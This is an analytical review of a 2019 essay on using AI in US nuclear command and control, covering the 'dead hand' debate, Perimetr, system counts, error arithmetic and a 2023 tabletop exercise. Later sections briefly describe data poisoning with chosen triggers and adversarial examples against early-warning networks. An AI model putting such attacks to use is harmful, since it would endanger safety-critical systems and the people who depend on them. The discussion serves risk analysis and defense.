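# Reiner and Wehsener on Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control

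## Nuclear command and control, and the 2019 dispute over a "dead hand"

*The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* is an essay by Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener on where the United States might use artificial intelligence in the systems that control its nuclear weapons. It appeared on 4 November 2019 in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine. Reiner, a former Pentagon official, ran Technology for Global Security (Tech4GS), a think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Wehsener was a research analyst there. They rejected the idea of a machine that could order a nuclear launch, but they thought modern machine learning was worth exploring in many supporting systems, as long as those systems were chosen with great care.

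Reiner and Wehsener were responding to an August 2019 article that proposed an American "dead hand". They use the phrase for an automated system that reads warning data and may order a launch without needing human approval.

### From detection to orders

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, equipment and procedures through which a US president learns of an attack, decides what to do and gets orders to nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which the military accumulated over decades without a single design. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that many of these components also serve conventional forces. An attack on a radar or satellite in a conventional war could therefore look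 like the start of a nuclear one.

In an attack, satellites would detect the infrared glow of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missile in the middle of its flight. According to Harvey, once officers have assessed the data, the system has to connect the president with senior advisers in a conference, send the president's decision to the forces as an authenticated "emergency action message", and keep control of any surviving forces. Command posts in the Pentagon and Omaha handle much of this, with aircraft as a backup if those posts are destroyed.

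The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, a policy called launch under attack. Russian missiles would take about thirty minutes to arrive, and the policy leaves the president only a few minutes to decide, according to the nonprofit NTI.

Cortino and Murphy describe a strict "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, whatever the state of the network, and must never go off by accident or without that order. The two halves conflict because an extra lock or check makes an unauthorized launch less likely but also gives a valid order one more place to fail. A dead hand makes the "always" half easier to meet, and the dispute is over how much it raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

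Early warning, the part of NC3 that detects and assesses possible launches, involves the same trade-off. It can produce a false positive, a warning of an attack that isn't happening, or a false negative, a failure to warn of a real one. The American safeguard against false positives is dual phenomenology, which means that officers look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, before they treat an attack as real. To take invented numbers, if each kind raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. That gain disappears if a shared fault can cause false alarms in both. Requiring both sensors to agree also increases false negatives. If each misses one real attack in a hundred, the rule will miss nearly two in a hundred.

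Confirming an attack also takes time. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with Cold War officials, General Varfolomei Korobushin of the Soviet missile forces described a similar Soviet rule. Satellites could detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider the attack confirmed until radar had established the trajectory, which left about 14 minutes before the first warhead would land.

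Computers have been part of this work since the 1950s, when the American SAGE system linked the centers that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles through one of the first computer networks. Software of that generation follows rules that engineers write by hand, such as a rule to flag any object with a certain speed and heading. People can therefore find out why an alarm went off by reading the rule that triggered it.

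In deep learning, the technique that interested Reiner and Wehsener, engineers instead show a many-layered neural network a great many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the right answers. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, and often nobody can say afterwards what it is. Reiner and Wehsener loosely describe such networks as constantly learning from themselves, but developers commonly stop adjusting a network's numbers before putting it to use. The network's behavior comes from its examples, which matters for early warning because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. An early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told Field (2019) for *Strangelove redux*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

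### Perimetr and the Emergency Rocket Communications System

Both superpowers feared that a first strike would cut their leaders off from their missiles, so both put radio transmitters on rockets. The American version, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, dates from 1961. If leaders could not send orders through normal channels, a ballistic missile would carry a transmitter up to broadcast the launch codes.

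The Soviet version was Perimetr. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message containing part of the unlock codes to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one missile launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields, and the missiles would have launched without help from local crews.

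The system followed a short chain of hand-written rules, which Gizmodo reproduced from a 2009 Wired article. A high official had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, radiation and pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it found them, it checked whether the line to the General Staff still worked. If the line worked and some time passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. If the line had failed, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker.

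Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker were there to do. Reiner and Wehsener write that humans "were to be fully involved, no matter what", and that the machine only combined information for the person in charge. Blair describes a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else runs by itself. Two of the men Hines interviewed described a more automatic system. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on strategic arms in the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that a leader would unblock the system and that automatic triggers, sensitive to light, shock and radiation, would then fire the command rockets. Korobushin said that nobody needed to push a button, though the system would be activated only in a crisis. A third interviewee, Viktor Surikov, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected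 it on Korobushin's advice.

Surikov's version fits the later research better. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a web summary of David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes how Soviet leaders planned a fully automatic system, then decided against it and built a semi-automatic one, with three duty officers in a concrete globe underground. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build Perimetr, also describes the system as less than fully automatic. So a human was probably in the loop. But "fully involved" still seems too strong for a few officers who were cut off from the world and had instructions for what to do when the lights on the panel changed.

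Perimetr may well still exist. General Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, said it was working and had been improved. According to Russian Defense Policy, he added that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time the system operated.

The United States never connected its rockets to an automatic trigger, which Reiner and Wehsener attribute to fear of accidents. According to Blair, certain commanders instead had authority, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil.

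### The proposal of August 2019

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the time available to respond to a nuclear attack was becoming too short for the existing command and control system. Soviet bombers had needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15, but American officials still believed they could detect an attack, decide and direct a response. Now Russia and China were building weapons that were faster or harder to detect. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND Corporation engineer who estimated that hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at around five times the speed of sound, might take perhaps six minutes from launch to impact.

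They considered three ways out before reaching their own:

- **Ride out the attack.** The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, and decide afterwards. This means accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to NC3 itself.
- **Strike first.** Better intelligence could reveal preparations for an attack, and the president could preempt it. They call this "antithetical to American values".
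- **Put the adversary under the same pressure.** Missiles near its borders might push it toward arms control. If one nuclear power refuses to join, the result is a race for first-strike advantage.

The fourth option was an NC3 system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin said explicitly that this goes beyond Perimetr, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat without having to wait for an explosion.

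They hedged a good deal, calling AI "no panacea" and its failures "numerous". A program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nuclear war offers no such practice. They thought AI was best suited to helping humans detect an attack and pick a planned option, which might ease the time pressure "to a small degree". They said they cared less about which option America chose than about whether it faced the problem. With these caveats, the article's case that decision time is shrinking is stronger than its case that a machine should decide.

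Much of that case depends on the six-minute figure, which first appears as the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile and later as the most time a president might have to make a decision. If the flight lasts six minutes, detection and assessment use up most of that time and leave the president almost none to decide. A flight that short also requires a nearby launcher, since a missile at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometers in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that these missiles were still in development.

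### O'Brien's reply

The following month O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the strategic balance had not changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, which is launched on a ballistic missile and then maneuvers through the atmosphere, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so it gives leaders more warning, even if they can't tell where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports but cannot get near the command center in Nebraska. Cruise missiles off the coast have been able to threaten Washington for decades. Some American ballistic missile submarines are always at sea, whatever happens on land.

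O'Brien also objected that the data could be unreliable. Before a war, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed American sensors false information, and once fighting starts it will attack the sensors and the networks behind them. A launch system, unlike a Go program with a complete view of the board, might be working from corrupt or missing data. O'Brien was happy to have AI sort intelligence, and used a case from 1962 to show why. The CIA held photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. On this view, AI should help people make decisions but never make the decisions itself.

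The most important gap in O'Brien's reply is that it never deals directly with hypersonic cruise missiles, the source of the six-minute figure. Its point about older cruise missiles partly fills that gap. If a stealthy missile can already arrive with almost no warning, the United States has lived with very short decision times for years and has relied on forces that would survive an attack. Automation does little about stealth in any case, since software cannot respond to an attack that sensors haven't detected. If the sensors did detect a fast missile, a system built to respond within six minutes would have little time to wait for a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, a human check that Lowther and McGiffin's design does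 not include.

Horowitz told Field that a country with survivable nuclear forces can accept some loss of reaction time because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, but a faster launch order would not stop warheads already in flight or protect the people beneath them. It would allow silo-based missiles to be launched before they were destroyed, making retaliation more certain, which has some deterrent value.

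Lowther and McGiffin's strongest argument concerns decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders who can order retaliation. Submarines would survive, but someone would still have to give them an order. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to address this problem: mobile command posts, mid-air refueling for the next Air Force One, or a "letter of last resort" carried aboard each submarine. Such a letter is also a decision made in advance, like the responses in Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, but a human crew judges when to act on it.

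Part of O'Brien's case is dated, because the doubt that a computer could handle ambiguous data as well as a person was a judgment about the AI of 2019. The problem of severed feeds and the objection that nobody can hold a computer accountable don't depend on how capable the software is.

### The work behind the essay

Reiner and Wehsener's research was under way before the dispute began. In 2018 Tech4GS started a joint project on the long-term risks and opportunities of AI for international security with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Tech4GS relaunched as the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) on 30 July 2020, as it announced in *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020). IST's *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* uses the new name when it describes the project.

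On 22 and 23 January 2019, Tech4GS, the Nautilus Institute and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project brought fifty NC3 experts to the Hoover Institution. *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which Reiner co-wrote, summarized the discussion. Participants repeatedly raised the problem of complexity, which they called "the enemy of security", and noted that a system can have a catastrophic accident even when no component has failed. They thought AI might make NC3 more stable in some respects and expose it to new kinds of failure in others.

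Reiner and Wehsener also discussed time pressure, seven months before Lowther and McGiffin, but took the opposite approach. They suggest that a thorough rethinking of NC3's purpose would almost certainly downgrade launch under attack, except in a sustained crisis. A president who does not have to fire before the warheads land has much less need for a machine that can decide in six minutes.

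## What the November 2019 essay argues

Reiner and Wehsener thought the dead hand proposal pointed to real gaps in American NC3, even though they rejected the remedy. Their own argument has four steps:

1. AI is already in NC3. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both built what then counted as cutting-edge AI into their early warning systems. The open question is "where, to what extent, and at what risk" to use it.
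2. Modernization will bring more of it. The United States will replace much of its aging NC3 in the coming decade, and defense contractors tend to use a new technology wherever they can.
3. The government cannot design the new system alone, because private companies now drive innovation.
4. AI experts from outside government, including people who understand AI safety and security, should therefore join the debate.

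They add that American adversaries are probably moving to put new types of AI into their own systems, and that this calls for some response, though not a dead hand. They offer no evidence about what Russia or China was doing.

The essay's prediction that NC3 would be modernized has held up. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an official estimate that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, explains that many components use analog technology and that the military is only now converting them to digital. Neural networks work on digital data, so the conversion makes deep learning possible in parts of the system where it wasn't before.

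The claim that the government needs help also has good support, including from within the government. Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz directed the NC3 Enterprise Center at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. In *Modernizing the US nuclear deterrent*, an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Durham-Ruiz recalled that the Pentagon drove much of the country's innovation, and so attracted talented people, when it built the original NC3 system around 1960. Private companies now do most of the innovating and hire the best people. Strategic Command had already asked industry for ideas about future NC3, but a company that hopes to sell a system has little reason to call it a bad idea, so Reiner and Wehsener's appeal to people who study AI safety adds something.

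### Evidence of an internal debate

Reiner and Wehsener believed that officials were probably arguing intensely about AI in private, and that Lowther and McGiffin's article was a sign of this. They cited three other pieces of evidence, which are weaker than they look.

Reiner and Wehsener quote General John Hyten, who had recently led Strategic Command, as saying "I think AI can play an important part." The quotation comes from Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*. Hyten was answering a reporter's question about AI, and he immediately went on to insist on humans in the loop, because "there can be no mistakes and somebody has to check". They leave this out, although it supports their case against a dead hand. The full answer shows that Hyten was open to AI within limits, but not that anyone in the government disagreed with him.

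Reiner and Wehsener quote Durham-Ruiz's answer to a question about recruitment. Durham-Ruiz said the center needed systems engineers, computer engineers, data scientists, cognitive scientists and, last on the list, AI and machine-learning specialists. Durham-Ruiz also told McKinsey that all design options were "on the table", which leaves room for AI without mentioning it.

The last item is a study by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense. Doubleday (2017) reported in *DSB studying potential improvements for national leadership command capabilities* that the Pentagon had asked the board to identify shortfalls in the systems national leaders use for command and to recommend new concepts and technologies. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2019), which the Pentagon cleared for release six weeks after the essay appeared,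 has three recommendations: fix the current system's limitations while moving to a modern one, hold regular exercises and tests, and simplify management. None of them mentions AI. The board may have discussed AI at length in the full report, which is secret.

Reiner and Wehsener did not use some better evidence that was available. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, senior military leaders, including the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expressed skepticism about the dead hand proposal. This shows that officials were paying attention, but these officials all took the same side. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy at the time, did not mention AI directly. It is fair to conclude that some planners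 were thinking about AI in 2019, but the "intense internal debate" is a guess.

### Counting the candidates

Reiner and Wehsener found that estimates of the number of systems in NC3 ranged from 107 to 240. Larsen's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, an August 2019 report for Tech4GS, put the number at up to 160, depending on who is counting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimated 204, and the 2026 edition, published fifteen months later, gives 250, though the military presumably did not add 46 systems in that time.

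Part of the trouble is that nobody has settled what counts as one system. A 2015 review called NC3 systems "fractured and ill-defined" (Malone, *AFNWC’s NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary*). Larsen's own figures are hard to reconcile. The Air Force leads about 70 percent of all NC3 systems, which would be 112 out of 160, but the Air Force NC3 Center is responsible for only 62. The Air Force's announcement of the center also gives the figure of 62 (Pampe, *AFGSC stands up Air Force NC3 Center*). Either other Air Force offices look after the other 50 or the two figures count different things.

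Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 systems from public sources. After interviewing experts on machine learning and on NC3, they judged that about 39 percent of these, or roughly 39 systems, were plausible candidates for deep learning. They then write that "93-plus" systems could see deep learning integrated into their software and hardware. They don't show the calculation, but the figure matches 39 percent of the highest estimate of the total:

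0.39 × 240 = 93.6

The lowest estimate would give about 42 systems, and Larsen's would give about 62. The answer therefore depends on which total is used, and that choice was not based on the interviews.

The multiplication is also valid only if the systems Reiner and Wehsener couldn't identify resemble the ones they could. They used 99 publicly visible systems rather than a random sample from a complete list of 240. A random sample would have made 93 a reasonable estimate, with a margin of error of about 18 either way. Larsen describes the Navy as "considerably more tight-lipped" than the Air Force about nuclear matters, so Navy systems are probably underrepresented. Secrecy could distort the percentage in either direction. Equipment that handles launch codes may be more secret than average and less suitable for a network whose reasoning nobody can inspect, while secret intelligence systems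 that sift huge amounts of data may be more suitable.

If the total is 240, Reiner and Wehsener did not assess 141 of the systems. Without any assumption about those 141, the interviews show only that the number of plausible candidates is between 39 and 180. If the total is 107, only eight systems are missing and the range is 39 to 47. Even the 39 are hard to evaluate, because they don't say how many experts took part, what made a candidate "plausible" or how often the experts disagreed.

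Reiner and Wehsener say their figure leaves out space systems because the unclassified analyses they had seen usually did. Larsen's count of 160, however, does include satellites. Reiner and Wehsener regard many space systems as prime candidates too. Including these systems could raise their figure considerably, because the Congressional Research Service counts missile-warning satellites and hardened communications satellites as part of NC3.

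A more basic limit, which they acknowledge, is that none of the designers they had spoken with reported any intention to put deep learning into these systems. The 93 is therefore an estimate of where the technology might fit, and is weak evidence of what the military was going to build. Officials have since become more enthusiastic. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command says that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3.

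### What the candidate systems do

Reiner and Wehsener single out the functions of signal processing, frequency modulation, and voice and data communications. Signal processing means getting useful information out of a raw signal, such as a faint radio message in heavy static. Frequency modulation encodes information in small changes to the frequency of a radio wave, as in FM radio.

The essay doesn't explain what deep learning would do here, but one possible use is recovering messages from distorted signals. Engineers usually do this with mathematical models of the noise and distortion. A neural network could instead learn from many recorded examples, which might help if jamming or a nuclear explosion distorted the signal in a way the models didn't cover. Mishra and Reiner list recognizing electromagnetic signals among the tasks that deep learning has improved. Saltini and colleagues suggest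 another use, routing messages during an attack faster than people can.

Reiner and Wehsener name three examples. One is the Modified Miniature Receiver Terminal (the military's name uses "Receive"), which picks up very-low-frequency radio signals. These signals travel a long way but carry little data. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the terminal can survive an attack and gives missile launch control centers and airborne command posts a common way to receive orders from national leaders. On the command aircraft, it replaces receivers from the 1960s.

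The Common Submarine Radio Room is a standard set of communications equipment and software for US Navy submarines. Seawater blocks most radio waves. Saltini and colleagues write that the Navy therefore broadcasts continuously from about ten very-low-frequency stations around the world, whose signals reach some way below the surface. The broadcast goes only one way, so a submarine that misses a message can't use the same link to ask for a repeat.

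The third example, the Fixed Satellite Service, is odd because the term usually refers to a whole category of radio service, in which satellites connect ground stations at fixed positions. If Reiner and Wehsener counted it as one NC3 system, some of their "systems" are much bigger than others.

None of this equipment decides whether to launch, so Reiner and Wehsener say the plausible uses fall well short of Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Radios still matter a great deal to the "always/never" requirement, because a network that discarded a valid order as noise would violate the "always" half. The "never" half is better protected, since crews also check authentication codes before acting on an order.

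Other supporting systems, such as data analytics and decision support, come much closer to the launch decision. Reiner and Wehsener call these "obvious" areas for the technology. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that people could keep the final authority to launch while machines do most of the work of judging an enemy's intentions and narrowing down the possible responses. This objection hardly applies to a radio receiver, but it does apply to analytics and decision support, because keeping AI away from the launch order is not enough if AI chooses what the president sees.

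### The claimed benefits

In their conclusion, Reiner and Wehsener write that new AI techniques could bring "generous rewards". They could:

- identify false positives and false negatives;
- process and analyze data more efficiently, and so raise productivity;
- draw "previously inconceivable connections";
- improve decision aids;
- spot anomalous activity.

Reiner and Wehsener argue only for the step from efficiency to productivity. They assert the rest of the list without a test result, a worked example or an explanation of how the improvement would happen. Most of the benefits also concern warning and decision-making, but the three systems they name are for communications, and showing that deep learning could be used in a submarine's radio room doesn't establish that it would catch a false alarm.

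Later work fills in some of the missing reasoning. To reduce false positives without missing more real attacks, a warning system has to get more information out of its data. Saltini and colleagues describe how matching satellite detections against radar tracks can do this, and they expect AI to speed up the matching. That is plausible, though developers could test it only on simulated attacks.

The evidence is better for data processing and decision aids. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a program at the US-Canadian air defense command NORAD. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data had previously stayed in separate systems, and operators can now assess threats faster. Some of that gain presumably comes from simply connecting the data, which doesn't require deep learning.

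The promise of "previously inconceivable connections" is the hardest to assess. O'Brien's example of the *Aleksandrovsk* photographs shows that a missed connection can matter, but any analyst who saw those photographs side by side could have understood the connection. If a network found a connection that no human would have thought of, an officer with a few minutes to act might be unable to check it.

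### "AI is already there"

A problem with the first step of Reiner and Wehsener's argument is that "AI" changes meaning. They mean Cold War automation when they say that AI is already in NC3, but deep learning when they discuss what to do next. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) distinguishes automation and basic AI, which have been part of nuclear systems for decades, from the integration of modern machine learning, which is a new step.

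The difference matters because a military can use rule-based AI without adopting deep learning. Mishra and Reiner write that missile early warning relies on rule-based AI, which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the information to human operators to validate. They also note that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. If so, the long history of automation in NC3 is as much a reason to expect resistance to deep learning as to expect its adoption, because the planners accepted computers whose rules they could read.

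Reiner and Wehsener's second argument that integration is inevitable is that contractors will probably integrate any technology they can. This is a fair observation about defense spending, but it shows at most that integration is likely, and nuclear systems have stricter requirements than most of what contractors sell. Whether to integrate AI is still an open question for any particular system. Reiner and Wehsener raise it later in the essay, when they wonder if the 93 systems should have deep learning at all.

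They also argue that deep learning methods "do not appear dead at all", since they constantly learn, but networks often stop learning once they are in use. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its environment changes, which would be unnecessary if it were always learning. For nuclear systems, the advantage of a network that stays fixed after training is that the military uses the same version that engineers tested. However, it can become outdated, for instance if an adversary invents a new way to jam a signal.

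A dead hand is dangerous because it can order a launch without a human, whether it keeps learning or has stopped.

The best defense of Reiner and Wehsener is that they never recommend deep learning for all 93 systems. They ask which systems should have it, if any, and want experts to find where it would create the least unacceptable risk. In its own summary, IST describes them as making "the case for a nuanced discussion". For that purpose, they only need enough systems to show that the question deserves attention, and 39 would be enough. The loose use of "AI" also does less harm if their point is only that the subject isn't science fiction.

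This reply is mostly convincing, but a case-by-case assessment needs criteria. Reiner and Wehsener don't rank the candidate uses or say how much risk would be too much, so an engineer who agreed with the whole essay still wouldn't know whether to put a neural network in a submarine's radio room.

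## The risks the essay raised, and the authors' 2023 exercise

Instead of criteria, Reiner and Wehsener offer a list of questions about what might go wrong if the military put deep learning into 93 or more systems:

- How much does the error rate compound when many subsystems rely on fallible networks and pass their results "up the stack"?
- What happens to dual phenomenology, the two-sensor check on warnings?
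- What new openings for attack would adversaries have?
- Can engineers test for these dangers in advance, or will the whole system behave in ways that nobody could predict from its parts?
- Can verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need) work on a network whose reasoning nobody can explain?

Reiner and Wehsener leave all of these questions open. They also don't trace a path from a technical fault to escalation, such as how a misread radar signal could become a warning, then a briefing to the president, then an order. Simple arithmetic helps answer the questions about compounding errors and dual phenomenology, and both authors took up several of the others in later work.

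### Compounding errors

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 93 subsystems has a 0.001 probability of making an error on any given day, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 93 get through the day is 0.999 multiplied by itself 93 times, so the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.999^93 ≈ 0.089

or about 9%. Each subsystem errs only about once in three years, but there is an error somewhere in the system every eleven days or so.

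That doesn't mean a false warning of attack every eleven days. A faulty network in a radio, for instance, is more likely to garble a message than to create a false report of a missile. To produce a false warning, the error has to occur in a system that handles warning data and make something harmless look like an attack. It then has to get past the other sensors and the officers who check them.

The design of the next layer up therefore matters more than the 9%. That layer can catch the error by comparing its input with another source. If it treats the input as fact, the error continues upward, and by the time it reaches an officer, it may look as though several systems had confirmed it.

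The result also depends on the assumption that the subsystems fail independently. If all 93 contained the same flawed component, the chance of any error on a given day could fall to 0.1%, but when an error did occur, all 93 would fail together. Independent faults are easier to manage because a backup can take over. Hays recommends designing for "graceful degradation", so that one failure doesn't cascade through the system.

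### Two sensors with a shared fault

Shared faults do the most damage in early warning. In the earlier example, two independent sensors, each with a 0.001 daily chance of a false alarm, had a one-in-a-million chance of raising one together. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. Again with invented numbers, the probability of a double false alarm is

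0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times higher. A double false alarm that would have happened once in 2,700 years now happens about once in 54.

Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so better sensors help less than one might expect. If each sensor in a new network produced a tenth as many false alarms, but 5% of those had a shared cause, double false alarms would still be about five times as common as with the two older, independent sensors.

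Satellites and radars normally make different mistakes because they measure different things, so each can be used to check the other. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can fool an infrared sensor but not a radar. Deep learning could weaken this check if one network interpreted both sensors, or if two networks were trained on the same simulated attacks. For example, both sensors might correctly detect a research rocket, but both networks might classify it as a missile because the simulation never included research rockets.

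Something like this may be happening in China. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe Chinese military research that uses machine learning to combine data from many sensors into a single verdict. Combining the data cancels out some of the noise in each sensor, is faster, and still works if one sensor fails. But it can make it hard to tell which sensors detected the missile, and officers under time pressure may accept a high-confidence verdict without asking. Richter and Tom rely mostly on published technical papers and acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure what rules China applies before a launch.

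They suggest that a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would be one sign of a safeguard. This reasonably answers the essay's question about dual phenomenology, provided the algorithms also learn from separate data. The military would have to give up some of the speed and accuracy of sensor fusion, at least for the final confirmation of an attack.

### Deep learning in early warning

Anand, Arias and colleagues examined early warning in more detail in *Preemptive Discussions* (2021). The ten authors, who include an "Alexa W", presumably Wehsener, wrote it for a young experts' network run by BASIC, a nuclear policy think tank. They argue that deep learning could reduce both false positives and false negatives and give leaders more time to decide.

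A better network could do that, but any given network still has to trade one error against the other, which Anand and colleagues don't discuss. The network scores each signal by how much it resembles an attack, and someone has to choose the score that sets off the alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. Countries may choose different thresholds. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about false negatives, or missed attacks.

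The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. A hypothetical network might detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one peaceful day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, about 99.9% of its alarms will be false. If a crisis raises that chance to one in a hundred, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Officers who believe war is close therefore have good reason to take the alarm seriously, but if they have overestimated the danger, a false alarm could persuade them to act. This is one of the links between a technical fault and escalation that the essay leaves out.

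Anand and colleagues also describe how an adversary could attack a network. In data poisoning, the attacker puts corrupted examples into the training data so that the network learns to respond wrongly to a chosen trigger. An adversarial example is a small change to a trained network's input that makes it give the wrong answer, and an attacker may not need access to the training data to create one. Accidents can have similar effects. Rautenbach describes a program that consistently won Atari games until graduate students added one or two random pixels to the screen. Today's systems are much stronger than that one, but real attack data is still lacking.

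Engineers can estimate a network's error rate without understanding its reasoning, by running it on a large number of cases and counting the errors. By a standard statistical rule, they would need about three million simulated days without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the daily false-alarm rate is below one in a million. A computer could run that many, but the result would apply only to the kinds of day that the simulation contains.

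Testing the parts separately also misses their interactions. The 93 systems form 4,278 possible pairs, plus larger groups. Anand and colleagues warn of hidden feedback loops and of connections so tight that an error spreads before there is time to stop it. So the answer to the essay's question about verification is probably that testing can find many faults but can't rule out the rare combinations that matter most.

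A network that works perfectly could also be dangerous. Better surveillance might reveal where a country keeps the mobile missiles it relies on for retaliation, and that country might feel pressure to use them before losing them. Anand and colleagues say that earlier warning would give leaders time for preemption as well as crisis diplomacy. Reiner and Wehsener ask only about errors and attacks, so their list omits this risk.

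### The tabletop exercise

In February 2023 IST published *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study of what happens when AI enters NC3 and an adversary is trying to exploit it. Reiner was one of the four authors, and the State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the work. The team held roundtables, two workshops and a tabletop exercise. Participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI researchers, particularly from AI safety.

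In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on a larger role as the game went on:

1. **Initial integration.** AI entered individual parts of NC3, and adversaries tried to match or outdo it.
2. **Data fusion.** The separate outputs became a single stream of data.
3. **Decision support.** That stream fed an algorithm that advised the leader, and the algorithm then came under attack.
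4. **Targeting.** The decision-support system also began to help choose targets.

This resembles the "stack" in the 2019 essay, since bad data from the initial systems could affect the choice of targets.

Players trusted human sources more than machines and discounted the output of the decision-support tools. Some said that leaders know roughly how much to doubt a human source but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is.

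The AI researchers questioned whether the fictional systems were technically realistic. The policymakers also distrusted the systems, but because they found them hard to understand and couldn't tell a realistic system from an unrealistic one. Researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for examining a model, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a similar "translation problem" three years later, at a roundtable in February 2026.

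Players often asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, especially once everything depended on one fused stream. Some wanted to go back to the last dataset they trusted, though they weren't sure this was technically possible. The fear is well founded, because fusion removes the separate sources that would help officers notice the poisoning.

Players were nevertheless willing to leave systems they distrusted running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. This seems risky. One crisis would provide very few cases for judging accuracy, and it might end before anyone knew which outputs were correct. Leaders might also find it hard to ignore a warning, even from a system that was only being tested. It would be safer to record the outputs without showing them to anyone who advises the leader.

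The exercise's most useful idea was a technical expert's distinction between using AI to suggest a hypothesis, such as that an adversary is preparing to attack, and using it to confirm one. People still have to check a suggestion, so an error may only waste their time. But if they treat the output as confirmation, there may be no further check to catch an error. The technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend.

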